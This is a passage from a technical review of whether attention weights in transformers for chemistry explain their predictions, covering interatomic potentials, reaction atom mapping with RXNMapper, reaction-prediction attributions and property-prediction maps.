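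The learned exponents were nearly a linear function of the true ones, with an R² of 0.98. R² can be that high even when every exponent is off by the same factor, and with little training data the learned values were off. They got closer to the true values as training was scaled up.

This is much better evidence than the OMol25 curves, because the rule is known and the researchers changed it deliberately. If transformers just tended to attend to nearby points, changing α would not affect their attention. Attention might also narrow at larger α if the model used it only to find the relevant neighbours, since fewer neighbours then matter, but that wouldn't explain why the learned exponent approaches the true one.

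Even here, the weights can't be the pairs' contributions to the energy. Softmax divides the unnormalized weights by their sum, and if those weights follow 1/r^α, that sum is the quantity the model must predict. The following example uses α = 1 and one atom with two neighbours.

| | Neighbours at 1 and 2 Å | Neighbours at 2 and 4 Å |
|---|---|---|
| The atom's energy terms | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 |
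| Attention weights on the neighbours | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| The same with one extra token of fixed score | 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.29 and 0.14 |
| Weight on the extra token | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The energy halves, but the first set of weights doesn't change. If both neighbours have the same value vector, the atom's update doesn't change either. A model can recover the missing sum from the weight left over for an extra token, such as the one for charge. The most informative weight is then on a token that isn't an atom. A trained model may use another method, such as value vectors that depend on position.

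The value vectors matter for the exponent as well. Kreiman and colleagues explain how a transformer could represent a power law even though each head produces a Gaussian. It can add up several heads of different widths:

1/r^α ≈ Σₕ wₕ exp(−σₕr²)

The factors wₕ come from the value and output matrices, which an attention map leaves out. The table below shows how much they matter for α = 2 and six heads with σ = 4, 1, 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256 per Å². Setting wₕ = 1.39σₕ gives a good approximation. The last column averages the same six heads equally, as many attention plots do, and is scaled to equal 1 at 1 Å. For simplicity, both sums leave out softmax's normalization.

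| Distance | True 1/r² | Heads combined with wₕ | Plain average of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Å | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 Å | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 4 Å | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

The combined output falls by a factor of 16, while the average attention falls by less than half. The construction shows only what a transformer could do, and the trained models may work differently. But an exponent fitted to attention weights may differ from the exponent of the function the network computes.

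### Finding neighbours without weighing them

A network might use distance to find an atom's neighbours, and use the value vectors and later steps to work out what those neighbours contribute. Ellmen and colleagues provide some evidence for this from a task that doesn't involve energies. They gave a plain transformer the sequences and coordinates of about 36,000 protein chains and trained it to fill in hidden amino acids. To isolate the effect of distance, they set every amino acid to alanine and gave all of them the same position in the sequence. Attention in the early layers fell with distance along a Gaussian, and it spread out in later layers. A model trained without coordinates showed no such relation.

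The protein model shows the same broad pattern as the OMol25 model, with local attention first and wider attention later, although it was not trained on energies or forces. Having the coordinates raised the share of hidden amino acids it recovered from 23% to about 38%. Attention that falls with distance is therefore useful for more than computing physical interactions.

Shen, Tang and Ferguson (2025), in *Power law attention biases for molecular transformers*, took the opposite approach and wrote a power law into the attention weights:

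aᵢⱼ ∝ rᵢⱼ^p · exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d)

Shen and colleagues then removed the query–key part, so that only distance determined the weights. The models had eight layers, and the first four used the power law. With the exponent p fixed at −1, the loss for three total energies in QM9 rose by 2.2 to 4.3%. It rose by 0.6 to 2.7% when each head learned its own exponent, but by 16 to 17% when the learned exponents had to be negative. They suggest that total energies may depend less on complex structure. With p at −1, the loss for two orbital energies rose more, by 13.8 and 18.9%.

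In a layer whose attention weights depend only on distance, a carbon and an oxygen equally far from a given atom get the same weight from it. Any difference between their contributions must come from the value vectors or from later steps. The layer's attention map would show only distances, even if the model were very accurate.

The learned exponents also varied widely and did not cluster around the values expected from any physical law. This seems to conflict with the synthetic test, but Shen and colleagues used only one model size and two relatively small datasets. The synthetic test also produced wrong exponents when there was little data, so the scatter may depend on scale.

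### From the average to one atom

The OMol25 curves average over a huge number of atom pairs. They support a statement such as "nearby atoms usually get more attention in the early layers", but not "this oxygen matters more than that nitrogen for this molecule's energy". The project page for *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors*, the paper's original title, shows single atoms. A reader can click on an atom in one of eight molecules to see its attention in layer 5 and easily check how well it follows the average. The colours show only the weights, however, and Kreiman and colleagues did not alter any weights to see whether the predicted energy changed.

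They did test the output's dependence on distance in one case, a pair of water molecules. As the two oxygens move apart, the predicted interaction energy follows the curve from density functional theory (DFT), the quantum-chemical method behind OMol25. *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (2026) reports a related test of a model that also lets all atoms attend to one another. The model's error per atom stayed low when molecules were stretched or compressed, while the errors of two graph networks rose sharply under stretching. Both tests show that the output responds sensibly to distance, but not how much of that response depends on the attention weights.

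### Tracing the energy back to pairs of atoms

Relevance propagation starts at the output. It divides the predicted energy among the neurons of the last layer, then passes each neuron's share back to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σₘ zₘₖ) Rₖ

Here Rₖ is the share, or relevance, of neuron k, and zⱼₖ is neuron j's contribution to neuron k. If a neuron with relevance 2 receives contributions of 3 from nitrogen and 1 from hydrogen, nitrogen gets a relevance of 1.5 and hydrogen 0.5. Because the split uses contributions, in an attention layer it would include the value vectors, which made the contributions differ from the attention weights in the ethanol example.

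In *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks*, Esders, Schnake and colleagues (2025) applied a version for graph networks that also records the path, called a walk. In hydrogen cyanide, for example, one walk runs from nitrogen through carbon to hydrogen. The relevances of all walks add up to the predicted energy. Esders and colleagues measure how strongly two atoms interact in the model by adding up the relevance of every walk that contains both, including walks that pass through other atoms.

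One study examined SchNet and PaiNN, two graph networks that predict energies and forces without attention weights. Its experiment on a 42-atom peptide bears on whether a model learns how interactions should decay with distance when nothing forces it to. The experiment compared two three-layer PaiNN models trained on the peptide. Both let every atom exchange information with every other, but only one had a function that smoothly weakens distant interactions.

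| | With the distance function | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction strength | Falls steadily | Falls, then rises again at long distances |
| Force error (kcal/mol/Å) | 0.163 | 0.159 |
| Simulations that became unstable | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The model without the function was slightly more accurate on the test data but failed in most simulations, typically because an atom broke away from the molecule. This problem was visible in the relevance scores but not in the test error. The result also contrasts with the OMol25 transformer, whose attention decayed steadily with distance. That model was trained on a far more varied dataset, which may explain the difference. But attention and relevance also measure different things, so a transformer's attention could fall steadily with distance even if the contributions to its predicted energy do not.

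Relevance can also vary widely among pairs of atoms the same distance apart, and an average over distance hides this variation. In another three-layer PaiNN, which was stable in all 30 simulations, the strongest interaction at a given distance was typically about six times as strong as one near the weak end of the range. These differences depend on the atoms' elements and surroundings.

Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2025), in *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions*, kept the signs of the relevance scores to separate interactions that lower the energy from those that raise it. Their models represent each molecule of methane or water as a single bead. Contributions from groups of three beads were close to zero for methane but substantial for water, as expected from water's hydrogen bonds. An attention weight cannot show a three-body contribution or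 its sign, because it belongs to a pair and is always positive after softmax.

In a protein model with one bead per amino acid, they also replaced a leucine in a helix with the larger phenylalanine. The scores showed a less stable helix, in line with experiments. Scores also changed for contacts that did not involve the replaced amino acid.

Relevance scores also have weaknesses. Researchers must choose a rule for dividing contributions, and Bonneau and colleagues note that the rule is only approximate for networks with the SiLU function, which theirs use. Their scores therefore don't add up to the energy. They also stress that relevance divides up an existing prediction and does not measure how the prediction would respond to a small change. Esders and colleagues compared two networks and found that interactions between bonded nitrogen atoms were the strongest in SchNet's energy predictions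 but the weakest in PaiNN's. There is no accepted correct answer for such pairs, so it's hard to tell whether one network learned worse chemistry.

### Comparing the decay with quantum chemistry

Second derivatives of the energy have a correct answer. They form a table called the Hessian, whose entry for two atoms shows how much the force on one changes when the other moves slightly. Forces alone can't provide this. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains that, for any output describing a whole graph, first derivatives give one result per node, and only second derivatives give one per pair. The Hessian describes an infinitely small movement, so the test avoids the unfamiliar geometries that a displacement of 0.4 Å creates.

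In *Machine Learning Multiscale Interactions*, Solé, Suárez-Dou and colleagues (2026) plotted Hessian entries against distance for a chain of 15 alanines and compared them with DFT. Doubling the cutoff of the SO3krates model from 5 to 10 Å reduced its energy error from 1.75 to 1.07 kcal/mol, but its Hessian departed from the DFT curve at distances well within its range. Models with special long-range components had similar energy errors, but some of their curves oscillated or flattened out where the DFT curve did not. Solé and colleagues' own model followed the DFT curve up to about 45 Å.

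The same plot for the OMol25 transformer would show whether its energy follows the same decay with distance as its attention, including the flat part beyond 20 Å. The two exponents should differ, because a pair that contributes 1/r^α to the energy has Hessian entries that fall as 1/r^(α+2). For example, an energy term that falls as 1/r should give a Hessian exponent of −3.

To find out what the weights contribute beyond distance, researchers could replace each one with the average for its layer, head and distance, rescale each row to sum to 1, and recompute the energy. If the error barely changed, the model would need little more than the average weight at each distance, and an attention map of one molecule would add almost nothing to a table of its interatomic distances. A large increase in error would mean that the model depends on how individual weights differ from those averages.

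## Attention as a tool for matching atoms across a chemical reaction

Atom mapping means matching each atom in the product of a reaction to the atom it came from in the starting materials. Researchers can check attention weights atom by atom on this task because each product atom comes from one particular starting atom.

Acetic acid and methanol, for example, react to form methyl acetate and water. In SMILES, with the water left out, the reaction is CC(=O)O.CO>>CC(=O)OC. The oxygen that joins the two halves of methyl acetate normally comes from methanol, but the product would look the same if it came from the acid's OH group.

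*Automatic mapping of atoms across both simple and complex chemical reactions* (Jaworski, Szymkuć and colleagues, 2019) explains that atom maps help chemists extract reaction rules from databases and identify metabolic pathways. Finding the right map is hard because the number of possible maps grows quickly with the number of atoms. Ten carbon atoms can be paired in more than three million ways (*MAPPA*; Zou, Nieto Faza and colleagues, 2026). An old shortcut is to choose the map that breaks and forms the fewest bonds, but some reactions, including certain rearrangements, don't follow this rule.

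### From one attention head to a map

In *Extraction of organic chemistry grammar from unsupervised learning of chemical reactions*, Schwaller, Hoover and colleagues (2021) trained a small transformer to fill in randomly hidden tokens in 2.8 million patent reactions written as SMILES. The training data included no atom maps. When they looked through the model's attention maps, they noticed that some heads linked product atoms to the matching atoms in the starting materials.

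The model has 96 attention heads, 8 in each of its 12 layers. To choose one, Schwaller and colleagues compared the heads' maps for 996 reactions with those from NameRXN, a program based on handwritten rules. Head 6 in layer 11 matched NameRXN's maps most closely. They therefore used labels to choose the head, though not to train the model. They then tested the head on 49,000 other reactions, which provides much stronger evidence than a few hand-picked maps of one molecule.

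Their tool, RXNMapper, first adds up the attention weights in both directions between each product atom i and each starting atom j:

sᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ

It ignores pairs of different elements, matches the two atoms with the highest score, and removes them from the competition. It then multiplies the scores between their neighbours by 90, because atoms that were neighbours before a reaction usually remain neighbours. These steps repeat until every product atom has a partner. With invented scores for methyl acetate:

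| Product atom | Starting atom | Score at first | Score after the first match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon of the OCH₃ group | Methanol's carbon | 0.8 | Matched |
| Joining oxygen | Acid's OH oxygen | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Joining oxygen | Methanol's oxygen | 0.3 | 27 |

The raw attention is higher for the wrong oxygen, and the neighbour rule corrects this. But if the two carbonyl carbons had been matched first, the rule would have raised the wrong oxygen's score to 45. The map therefore depends on the bonds and the order of matching as well as on attention. The paper's main text doesn't give the accuracy without the neighbour rule, so it is unclear how accurate the map would be with the attention weights alone. The ban on matching different elements made almost no difference, which suggests that the head had already learned to link atoms of the same element.

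### How accurate the maps are

RXNMapper's maps matched the NameRXN reference for 96.8% of the 49,000 test reactions. Schwaller and colleagues inspected the 1,551 mismatches and judged RXNMapper's map to be wrong in only 284 cases and better than the reference in 436. After counting equivalent maps as correct and leaving out questionable records, they calculated an accuracy of 99.4%.

Because they inspected only the mismatches, any error that RXNMapper shared with the reference counted as correct. Chen, An and colleagues (2024), in *Precise atom-to-atom mapping for organic reactions*, checked 3,000 reactions by hand and found a common shared error in ester hydrolyses, which made up 6.6% of them. In these reactions, water splits an ester into an acid and an alcohol. The acid's new OH oxygen comes from the water, but RXNMapper and the reference both mapped it to an oxygen in the ester, a mapping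 that requires fewer bond changes. Correcting for such errors lowered RXNMapper's accuracy on a filtered version of the collection from 98.1% to 96.2%. RXNMapper's developers had chosen its attention head using references from the same collection, so they may have favoured a head that makes this mistake.

Results on other collections vary much more. The table compares RXNMapper with LocalMapper, which Chen and colleagues trained on maps labelled by chemists, and with the mapper from *Neural Petri flows for chemical reactions* (Escrig Molina and Probst, 2026), which has no learned weights and looks for the fewest bond changes. It also includes results from *RXNMapper-v2* (Grandjean, Raffaud and colleagues, 2026). Golden is a curated collection of 1,851 reactions, and Pistachio is a commercial database from which Grandjean and colleagues sampled 2,460 reaction classes.

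| Test set | Tested by | RXNMapper | LocalMapper | Fewest bond changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent reactions, corrected | Chen and colleagues | 96.2% | 98.5% | – |
| 62 complex reactions | Chen and colleagues | 59.7% | 69.4% | – |
| Golden, all reactions | Zou and colleagues | 83.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Golden, reaction centres compared | Escrig Molina and Probst | 87.4% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| USPTO-3k (patents) | Escrig Molina and Probst | 93.5% | 97.8% | 92.1% |
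| Recon3D (metabolism) | Escrig Molina and Probst | 48.7% | 50.8% | 57.9% |
| Pistachio sample | Grandjean and colleagues | 85.1% | 80.6% | – |
| AstraZeneca's medicinal chemistry | Grandjean and colleagues | 96.8% | 94.1% | – |

Each of the four groups has its own mapper, and Schwaller is a co-author of *RXNMapper-v2*, so these comparisons aren't fully independent. All four groups found that RXNMapper works well on reactions like those in its training data, but much less well on metabolic and mechanistically complex ones.

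The last column shows how well structural comparison works without any learning. A head that only matched atoms with similar surroundings would get many maps right without any information about how the reactions proceed. Some of RXNMapper's successes seem to require more than this. It correctly mapped two rearrangements of the carbon skeleton on which four other tools, including ChemDraw and Indigo, had failed. But Grandjean and colleagues found that it and its successors still incorrectly map most Cope rearrangements, which also reorganize the carbon skeleton. The wrong maps tend to pair atoms with similar surroundings. *AutoTemplate* also notes that RXNMapper makes more errors at the reaction centre, where bonds change and where chemists most want to identify the atoms.

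For *RXNMapper-v2*, Grandjean and colleagues retrained the model and compared 8 heads in each of the last three layers at 150 points during training, or 3,600 combinations. Accuracy rose from 86.4% to 89.1% on Golden and from 85.1% to 87.3% on the Pistachio sample. They credit better selection of the head and training point more than new training data, since training on a much larger collection added only 0.7 points on Pistachio. But the new model also came from a different training run, so comparing it with the original doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

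### Does the model use this head?

RXNMapper's accuracy shows that the weights of one head carry correct chemical information. This is much better evidence than a coloured drawing, because the reference answers don't depend on the model and the tests cover thousands of reactions. That accuracy is enough for someone who only needs atom maps. *CarAT* (2025), for instance, uses RXNMapper to trace carbon atoms through industrial value chains, which requires correct maps but no explanation of the model.

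The result does not prove that the model needs this head to fill in hidden tokens. Reading one head's weights leaves much of the model's inner workings unexplained, although Chemistry World's *Artificial intelligence works out the grammar of chemical reactions* credits the researchers with opening the black box.

There is good reason to suspect that the model uses the head. Suppose a reaction leaves a chlorine on a ring unchanged, and we hide that chlorine in the product. The surrounding tokens may allow fluorine, chlorine or bromine, but the starting materials show which it is. A head that attends to the matching atom there could copy its identity to the hidden position. However, another head could do the same, or earlier layers could already have passed the information to nearby tokens. A head can also attend to the right token without having much effect on the output. And when RXNMapper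 maps a reaction, no token is hidden, so the model has nothing to fill in.

An ablation on reactions with hidden tokens would settle this:

1. Hide product atoms like the chlorine and record the probability the model gives to the correct token.
2. Replace the output of head 6 in layer 11 with its average over many reactions, and record the probability again.
3. Do the same for each of the other seven heads in that layer.

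If the probability falls much further for head 6 than for the others, the model relies on head 6. Researchers should also switch off all the heads that produce good atom maps together, in case one takes over from another. The model uses the same weights in every layer, so deleting head 6's matrices would disable it in all 12 layers. To test the head in layer 11, they have to change its output only in that layer.

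Researchers could also leave the head on and redirect its attention from the matching chlorine to a bromine elsewhere in the starting materials. If the model then fills in bromine, the head must be supplying the atom's identity.

The main text of the RXNMapper paper reports no ablation of this head, and Grandjean and colleagues also chose heads by mapping accuracy. LocalMapper largely avoids the problem because Chen and colleagues trained the weights of its last attention layer to match atoms, and those weights are the model's output.

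### Attention on the reaction centre

Schwaller, Probst and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping the Space of Chemical Reactions Using Attention-Based Neural Networks*, trained a BERT model to name a reaction's type. The model's labels matched those of a rule-based program on 98.2% of 132,000 test reactions from 792 classes. To explain how the model recognizes a reaction, they took the summary token it predicts from and plotted that token's attention in each layer for two reactions.

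In the two reactions examined, attention in the early layers was weak on all tokens. In the middle layers, it tended to fall on either the starting materials or the product. In the last layers, it was strongest on the reaction centre and on starting materials typical of the reaction class. One of the reactions was an Eschweiler–Clarke methylation, which differs from other methylations in using formaldehyde and formic acid. The researchers argue that the model has to focus on such details to name the reaction.

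The model must get this information from somewhere, since it could hardly reach 98.2% without it. But after several layers of mixing, a large weight on formic acid doesn't show that the prediction depends on it. Replacing formic acid with another reagent and checking whether the predicted class changes would test that dependence directly. Two plots also can't show how often the pattern occurs.

In *Retrosynthetic reaction pathway prediction through neural machine translation of atomic environments*, Ucak, Ashyrmamatov and colleagues (2022) likewise use two reactions to argue that their model attends most to the parts of a molecule that change. In *Bridging the Gap between Chemical Reaction Pretraining and Conditional Molecule Generation*, Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) interpret attention maps of starting materials as evidence that their model identifies reactive atoms.

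### The right product for the wrong reason

In *Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction*, Kovács, McCorkindale and Lee (2021) changed the input to the Molecular Transformer to test what its predictions depend on. The model takes the starting materials as SMILES and predicts the product.

One example is a Friedel–Crafts acylation of fluorobenzene, a benzene ring with one fluorine. The reaction attaches an acyl group (a carbonyl group with a carbon chain) to the ring, either next to the fluorine (ortho), one position further along (meta) or opposite it (para). Fluorine favours the para position, and a patent reports a 90% yield of the para product. The model correctly predicted this product.

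To find out why, Kovács and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the difference between the probabilities of the para and meta products. If they had explained the probability of one product alone, every atom would have seemed important, because losing even a distant carbon would make the product wrong. They compared each group's score with the share it would get if the difference were spread evenly over all tokens. For example, if the difference were 0.6 and there were 30 tokens, the fluorine's even share would be 0.02.

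The fluorine scored low and the reagent much higher, which suggested that the model had chosen the para position without regard to the fluorine. Kovács and colleagues tested this by replacing the fluorine with groups that direct the reaction to the meta position. The model still predicted the para product, which was now wrong. For one of these groups, an amide, the score correctly indicated meta, but the model still predicted para.

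The error may have come from the training data, where para products were so common that a model could get 98% of these training reactions right by always choosing para. To check this, Kovács and colleagues trained new models on artificial reactions and tested them on 177 para and 177 meta reactions.

| Para and meta reactions in training | Predictions on the balanced test |
|---|---|
| 3,100 and 3,100 | Para and meta equally often |
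| 2,790 and 310 | Too many para, though fewer after longer training |
| 3,000 and 30 | Never learned to predict meta |

The experiment supports their explanation, with two reservations. The first model predicted both products equally often, but it may not have predicted the right one for each reaction. The last training set contained only 30 meta reactions, so the model may have failed because it had too few examples, regardless of the ratio.

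Integrated gradients can also provide evidence that a model's prediction rests on sound chemistry. In an epoxidation, which adds an oxygen across a carbon–carbon double bond, the Molecular Transformer chose the correct one of two double bonds. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the two methyl groups that make this bond more reactive. Kovács and colleagues conclude that the model made the correct prediction for the right reason, and it also correctly predicted two more epoxidations from the literature. This evidence is weaker than in the fluorobenzene case because the two products' probabilities differed by only 0.025 and Kovács and colleagues didn't report removing the methyl groups.

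An attention map for fluorobenzene could mislead, though Kovács and colleagues didn't examine attention weights. The model has to copy the fluorine into the product's SMILES, so the fluorine may well receive a large attention weight. It would then look important on the map, even though replacing it with a meta-directing group doesn't change where the model puts the acyl group.

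## Attention maps that agree with chemists in property prediction

Predicting solubility or toxicity, unlike atom mapping, has no correct answer for each atom. Papers on property prediction therefore usually compare attention maps with what chemists already know, by pointing out that the highlighted atoms belong to functional groups known to affect the property.

### Six heads and the atoms they favour

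Maziarka and colleagues made the most careful comparison of this kind. They trained their Molecule Attention Transformer, which has 8 layers of 16 heads, on 2 million molecules to predict the features of hidden atoms, hiding 15% of the atoms in each molecule. They then looked through the attention matrices, chose six first-layer heads that focused on only a few atoms, and described each by a chemical pattern, such as "sulphur".

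A description based on a few drawings could easily be wrong, so they checked it on molecules from BBBP, a dataset that records whether a compound can pass from the blood into the brain. For each head, they averaged the attention each atom received and compared the atoms that fit the pattern with all the others. Hydrogens aren't counted as neighbours in the table.

| Atoms in the pattern | Mean weight, matching atoms | Mean weight, other atoms | Ratio |
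|---|---|---|---|
| Aromatic carbons with two neighbours | 0.136 | 0.008 | 17 |
| Sulphur | 0.330 | 0.001 | 330 |
| Nitrogen outside rings | 0.061 | 0.002 | 31 |
| Double-bonded oxygen, as in carbonyls | 0.095 | 0.006 | 16 |
| Aromatic atoms with three neighbours | 0.043 | 0.006 | 7 |
| Nitrogen in aromatic rings | 0.228 | 0.005 | 46 |

All six differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but with this many atoms even a tiny difference would be, so the ratios are more convincing. This is a real test because it has comparison atoms and the descriptions could have failed. However, the weights vary a lot within a pattern. For double-bonded oxygen, the standard deviation (0.120) is larger than the mean.

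It is less surprising that the heads have chemical descriptions at all. In the first layer, no information has passed between atoms yet, so an atom's key depends only on its own 26 input numbers. These include its counts of neighbours and hydrogens and are enough to identify all six patterns. For example, the double-bonded oxygen is an uncharged oxygen with one neighbour and no hydrogens. Any first-layer head that favours a few atoms has to select them by features like these, and chemists will have names for many of the combinations. Training probably determined how strong the preference is. A 330-fold ratio corresponds to a difference of about 5.8 in the scores before softmax, which would be large for a head with random parameters, but the paper doesn't report results for an untrained network for comparison.

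Maziarka and colleagues describe the heads of the network trained to predict hidden atoms. They take only the molecules from BBBP, not its blood–brain labels, so the sulphur head gives no evidence about whether sulphur affects entry into the brain.

This model also adds fixed distance and bond terms to the learned weights. It multiplies the learned weights by 0.33 and adds 0.33 × e⁻ᵈ for an atom at distance d (in Å). If the three factors add up to 1, it adds 0.34 for a bonded atom. A distant sulphur with an attention weight of 0.330 then gets a total of about 0.11, while a carbon bonded to the receiving atom, 1.5 Å away, gets 0.41 even if its attention weight is zero. An attention map would show the sulphur as dark and the carbon as white because it shows only the learned weights.

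The paper's closest test of the output on BBBP is the same retraining experiment as on FreeSolv. Without learned attention, the score fell from 0.723 to 0.692, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing the bonds gave 0.716, and removing the distances gave 0.729. Learned attention helps here too, but the experiment removes every head at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the sulphur head.

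### Functional groups on a few molecules

Most comparisons are much less thorough. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Molecular Property Prediction for Drug Discovery*, trained a SMILES transformer called MTL-BERT on 60 datasets of molecular properties at once. Each property has its own summary token, which can attend to the molecule's tokens but not to the other summary tokens, so one molecule gets separate attention maps for solubility and for mutagenicity. The maps seem to depend on the property. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the properties by how similar their attention weights were, LogP and LogD, two measures of how strongly a compound prefers oil to water, ended up together.

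Zhang and colleagues checked whether the weights were reasonable by looking at "some molecules" from two test sets. For solubility, polar groups appeared to get more attention. For the Ames test, which uses bacteria to detect mutagens, attention fell mainly on azide, nitrosamide, acyl chloride and nitrite groups. These are structural alerts, which chemists associate with mutagenicity because they are common in known mutagens. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many molecules they examined or the average weight on other atoms, so a reader can't tell how often the pattern fails.

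The solubility drawings are also labeled inconsistently, as LogS (solubility in water) in the text and LogD in the caption. Polar groups usually raise LogS and lower LogD, so a chemist could accept the same drawing for either property. This makes the drawing weak evidence of how the model predicts either one.

Each drawing also shows attention for one SMILES string, whereas MTL-BERT's final answer combines its predictions for several strings of the same molecule.

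### Iodine and bromine in unreliable predictions

*Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* interprets attention in the same way to explain predictions about another model's reliability. Its classifier, PROBE, takes the atom vectors computed by AIMNet2, an interatomic potential, and passes them through one attention layer with 32 heads. It estimates the probability that AIMNet2's energy is wrong by more than 1.64 kcal/mol, the median error on the training data. PROBE's predictions were correct for 71.6% of 3.76 million new molecules, compared with 60% for always predicting "reliable". For the 24% of molecules where its confidence was at least 90%, they were correct 93.2% of the time.

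An atom's importance score is its column sum over all heads, rescaled so that the scores add up to 1. In the main example, a molecule flagged as unreliable, iodine and bromine have by far the highest scores. In four more flagged molecules, scores are high for heavy halogens, sulphur with unusually many bonds, and phosphorus bonded to halogens. This makes chemical sense, because a potential tends to be less accurate for atoms that are rare in its training data. The paper's discussion treats the scores as more than a qualitative illustration, describing them as "identifying exactly which structural motifs drive an unreliable prediction".

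Column sums are easier to justify here than in a deep transformer, because no earlier attention layer in PROBE has mixed the atoms. But an atom can affect the answer without receiving any attention. PROBE adds each atom's own vector to its update, then merges the atoms' vectors by taking both the average and the maximum of each entry, so every atom contributes to the average and any atom can supply a maximum. Before PROBE applies attention, AIMNet2 has also passed information between atoms in three rounds, so the vector of a carbon next to iodine partly describes the iodine.

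Rare elements may stand out in almost any model. Most atoms in an organic molecule are carbon and hydrogen, and iodine's vector probably differs a lot from theirs, and so does its key. A head could easily give iodine an extreme weight whatever the classifier was trained to do. All five drawings show molecules that PROBE flagged, so they can't rule this out. A better comparison would include iodine-containing molecules that PROBE classifies as reliable. If iodine is just as dark in those, its high score doesn't explain the flag.

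As further support, the paper arranges molecules by the vectors PROBE computes for them and finds that those with iodine gather in the unreliable region. The maps and this arrangement come from the same trained classifier, although the paper describes them as two independent signals. Bromine fits the pattern less well, because in a second collection of 2.4 million molecules, those with bromine were spread over both the reliable and unreliable regions. Replacing the bromine in the main example with chlorine and running both models again would show whether PROBE's output depends on the bromine.

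### How much a match is worth

An attention map that agrees with chemists is evidence that the model relies on the highlighted group only if such a map is more likely when the model relies on the group than when it doesn't. Suppose a model correctly predicts that nitrobenzene is mutagenic, and we think there is a 50% chance that it relies on the nitro group, a known alert for mutagenicity. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much high attention on the nitro group should change that estimate.

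| Chance of a dark nitro group if the model relies on it | Chance if it doesn't | Our belief in reliance after seeing the map |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% |

There is good reason to think the second row is often closer to the truth, partly because chemists' expectations are easy to meet. In nitrobenzene, the rule "darken every atom that isn't carbon" marks exactly the nitro group, without any model. The same rule marks the polar groups that affect solubility, and it would mark part of each of the four alerts in the MTL-BERT drawings, since they all contain nitrogen, oxygen or chlorine. Researchers should therefore check whether their maps match chemists' knowledge better than this rule does.

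A match is even easier to find when there are many maps to choose from. If each map independently had a one in twenty chance of looking sensible, a set of 64 would contain at least one sensible-looking map 96% of the time. Maziarka and colleagues largely avoided this problem by testing their chosen heads on many molecules.

A model can also get the right answer from a feature that occurs alongside the functional group. For example, all aromatic nitro compounds have an aromatic ring, so a model could rely on the ring even while one of its attention heads gives high weight to the nitro group. Roth and Bajorath (2025) give a related warning in *Unraveling learning characteristics of transformer models for molecular design* that transformers that propose new compounds can produce results that look right for unexpected reasons.

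An accurate model must use some predictive features, and known structural alerts are the obvious candidates, but this argument is just as strong without an attention map.

### Two attributions for solubility

With no correct answer to check against, researchers can at least compare attributions with one another, as Hödl and colleagues did for their solubility models. They applied gradient-weighted attention to the network with a readout token and SHAP to the version that averages its token vectors. SHAP hides many combinations of tokens and scores each token by how much it changes the prediction on average. For the attention drawings, they used the twelve molecules nearest the centre of each of four clusters, which is much better than picking examples by eye.

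Gradient-weighted attention highlighted only a few atoms in each molecule, including chlorine on aromatic rings, oxygen in alcohols, carbonyls and acids, and single nitrogens. SHAP gave positive scores to oxygen and nitrogen and negative scores to the carbon skeleton, which is close to what a chemist would say about solubility in water.

Hödl and colleagues conclude that the attention-based scores mainly reflect how the model tells molecules apart, and that the model predicts solubility well "without fully learning a relevant physical context". This is possible, but an unexpected map doesn't prove it, for the same reason that an expected map doesn't prove reliance. The attribution method may be at fault, as they suspect, because it loses everything that lowers the predicted solubility. Chlorine on an aromatic ring usually makes a molecule less soluble, so using it would help a model predict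 solubility. It's unclear whether the chlorine's positive score reflects a mistake by the model or a flaw in the method.

SHAP's maps look better, but they were very similar for all versions of the model that average the token vectors, whether or not the transformer itself had been retrained on solubility. These versions differed a lot in accuracy. With a linear output layer, the average error in the logarithm of solubility on the most reliable measurements was 0.439 after retraining the whole network and 0.843 after training only the output layer. SHAP also often hides tokens in a way that leaves no valid molecule, which Hödl and colleagues compare to hiding random letters of a word.

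They measured the similarity of two maps a and b by their cosine:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two maps have the same proportions. Among the five more accurate models, which include both kinds of attribution, the average similarity was at least 0.77. Two maps can score this high even if they rank different atoms first. For example, the scores (2, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 2) for four atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.86.

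Gradient-weighted attention also often gave very different scores to symmetric groups in the same molecule. As with acetone's two CH₃ groups, the model may treat these groups differently because they have different positions in the SMILES string, so the difference in scores need not be an error of the method.

### The same molecule in different strings

Writing the same molecule as a different SMILES string tests how much an attribution depends on the string. Hartog, Krüger and colleagues did this for transformers that predict Ames test results in *Using test-time augmentation to investigate explainable AI* (2024). They wrote each molecule in its standard SMILES form and in up to ten random ones, matched the atoms across strings, and measured the distance between the attribution maps as 1 minus their cosine similarity. They compared eight attribution methods, including the last layer's attention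 weights and attention rollout.

The maps changed from string to string with every method. Last-layer attention and rollout changed least, while integrated gradients and SHAP were among those that changed most. Smaller changes don't necessarily mean attention is the better method, because a map that gives every atom the same score would never change, and the attention scores were spread widely over the tokens.

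Hartog and colleagues also included two controls. In the first, they left the transformer's parameters at their random starting values and trained only the classifier on top. In the second, they trained nothing. Their text gives prediction scores of 0.798 for the trained model, 0.763 for the first control and 0.474 for the second (0.5 is guessing), but their results table lists 0.676 and 0.652 for the controls. Hartog (2025), *Current Limitations of Text-based Molecular Representations for Machine Learning*, a thesis that summarizes the study, gives the share of correct answers as 0.5 for the random model and 0.74 for the best trained one.

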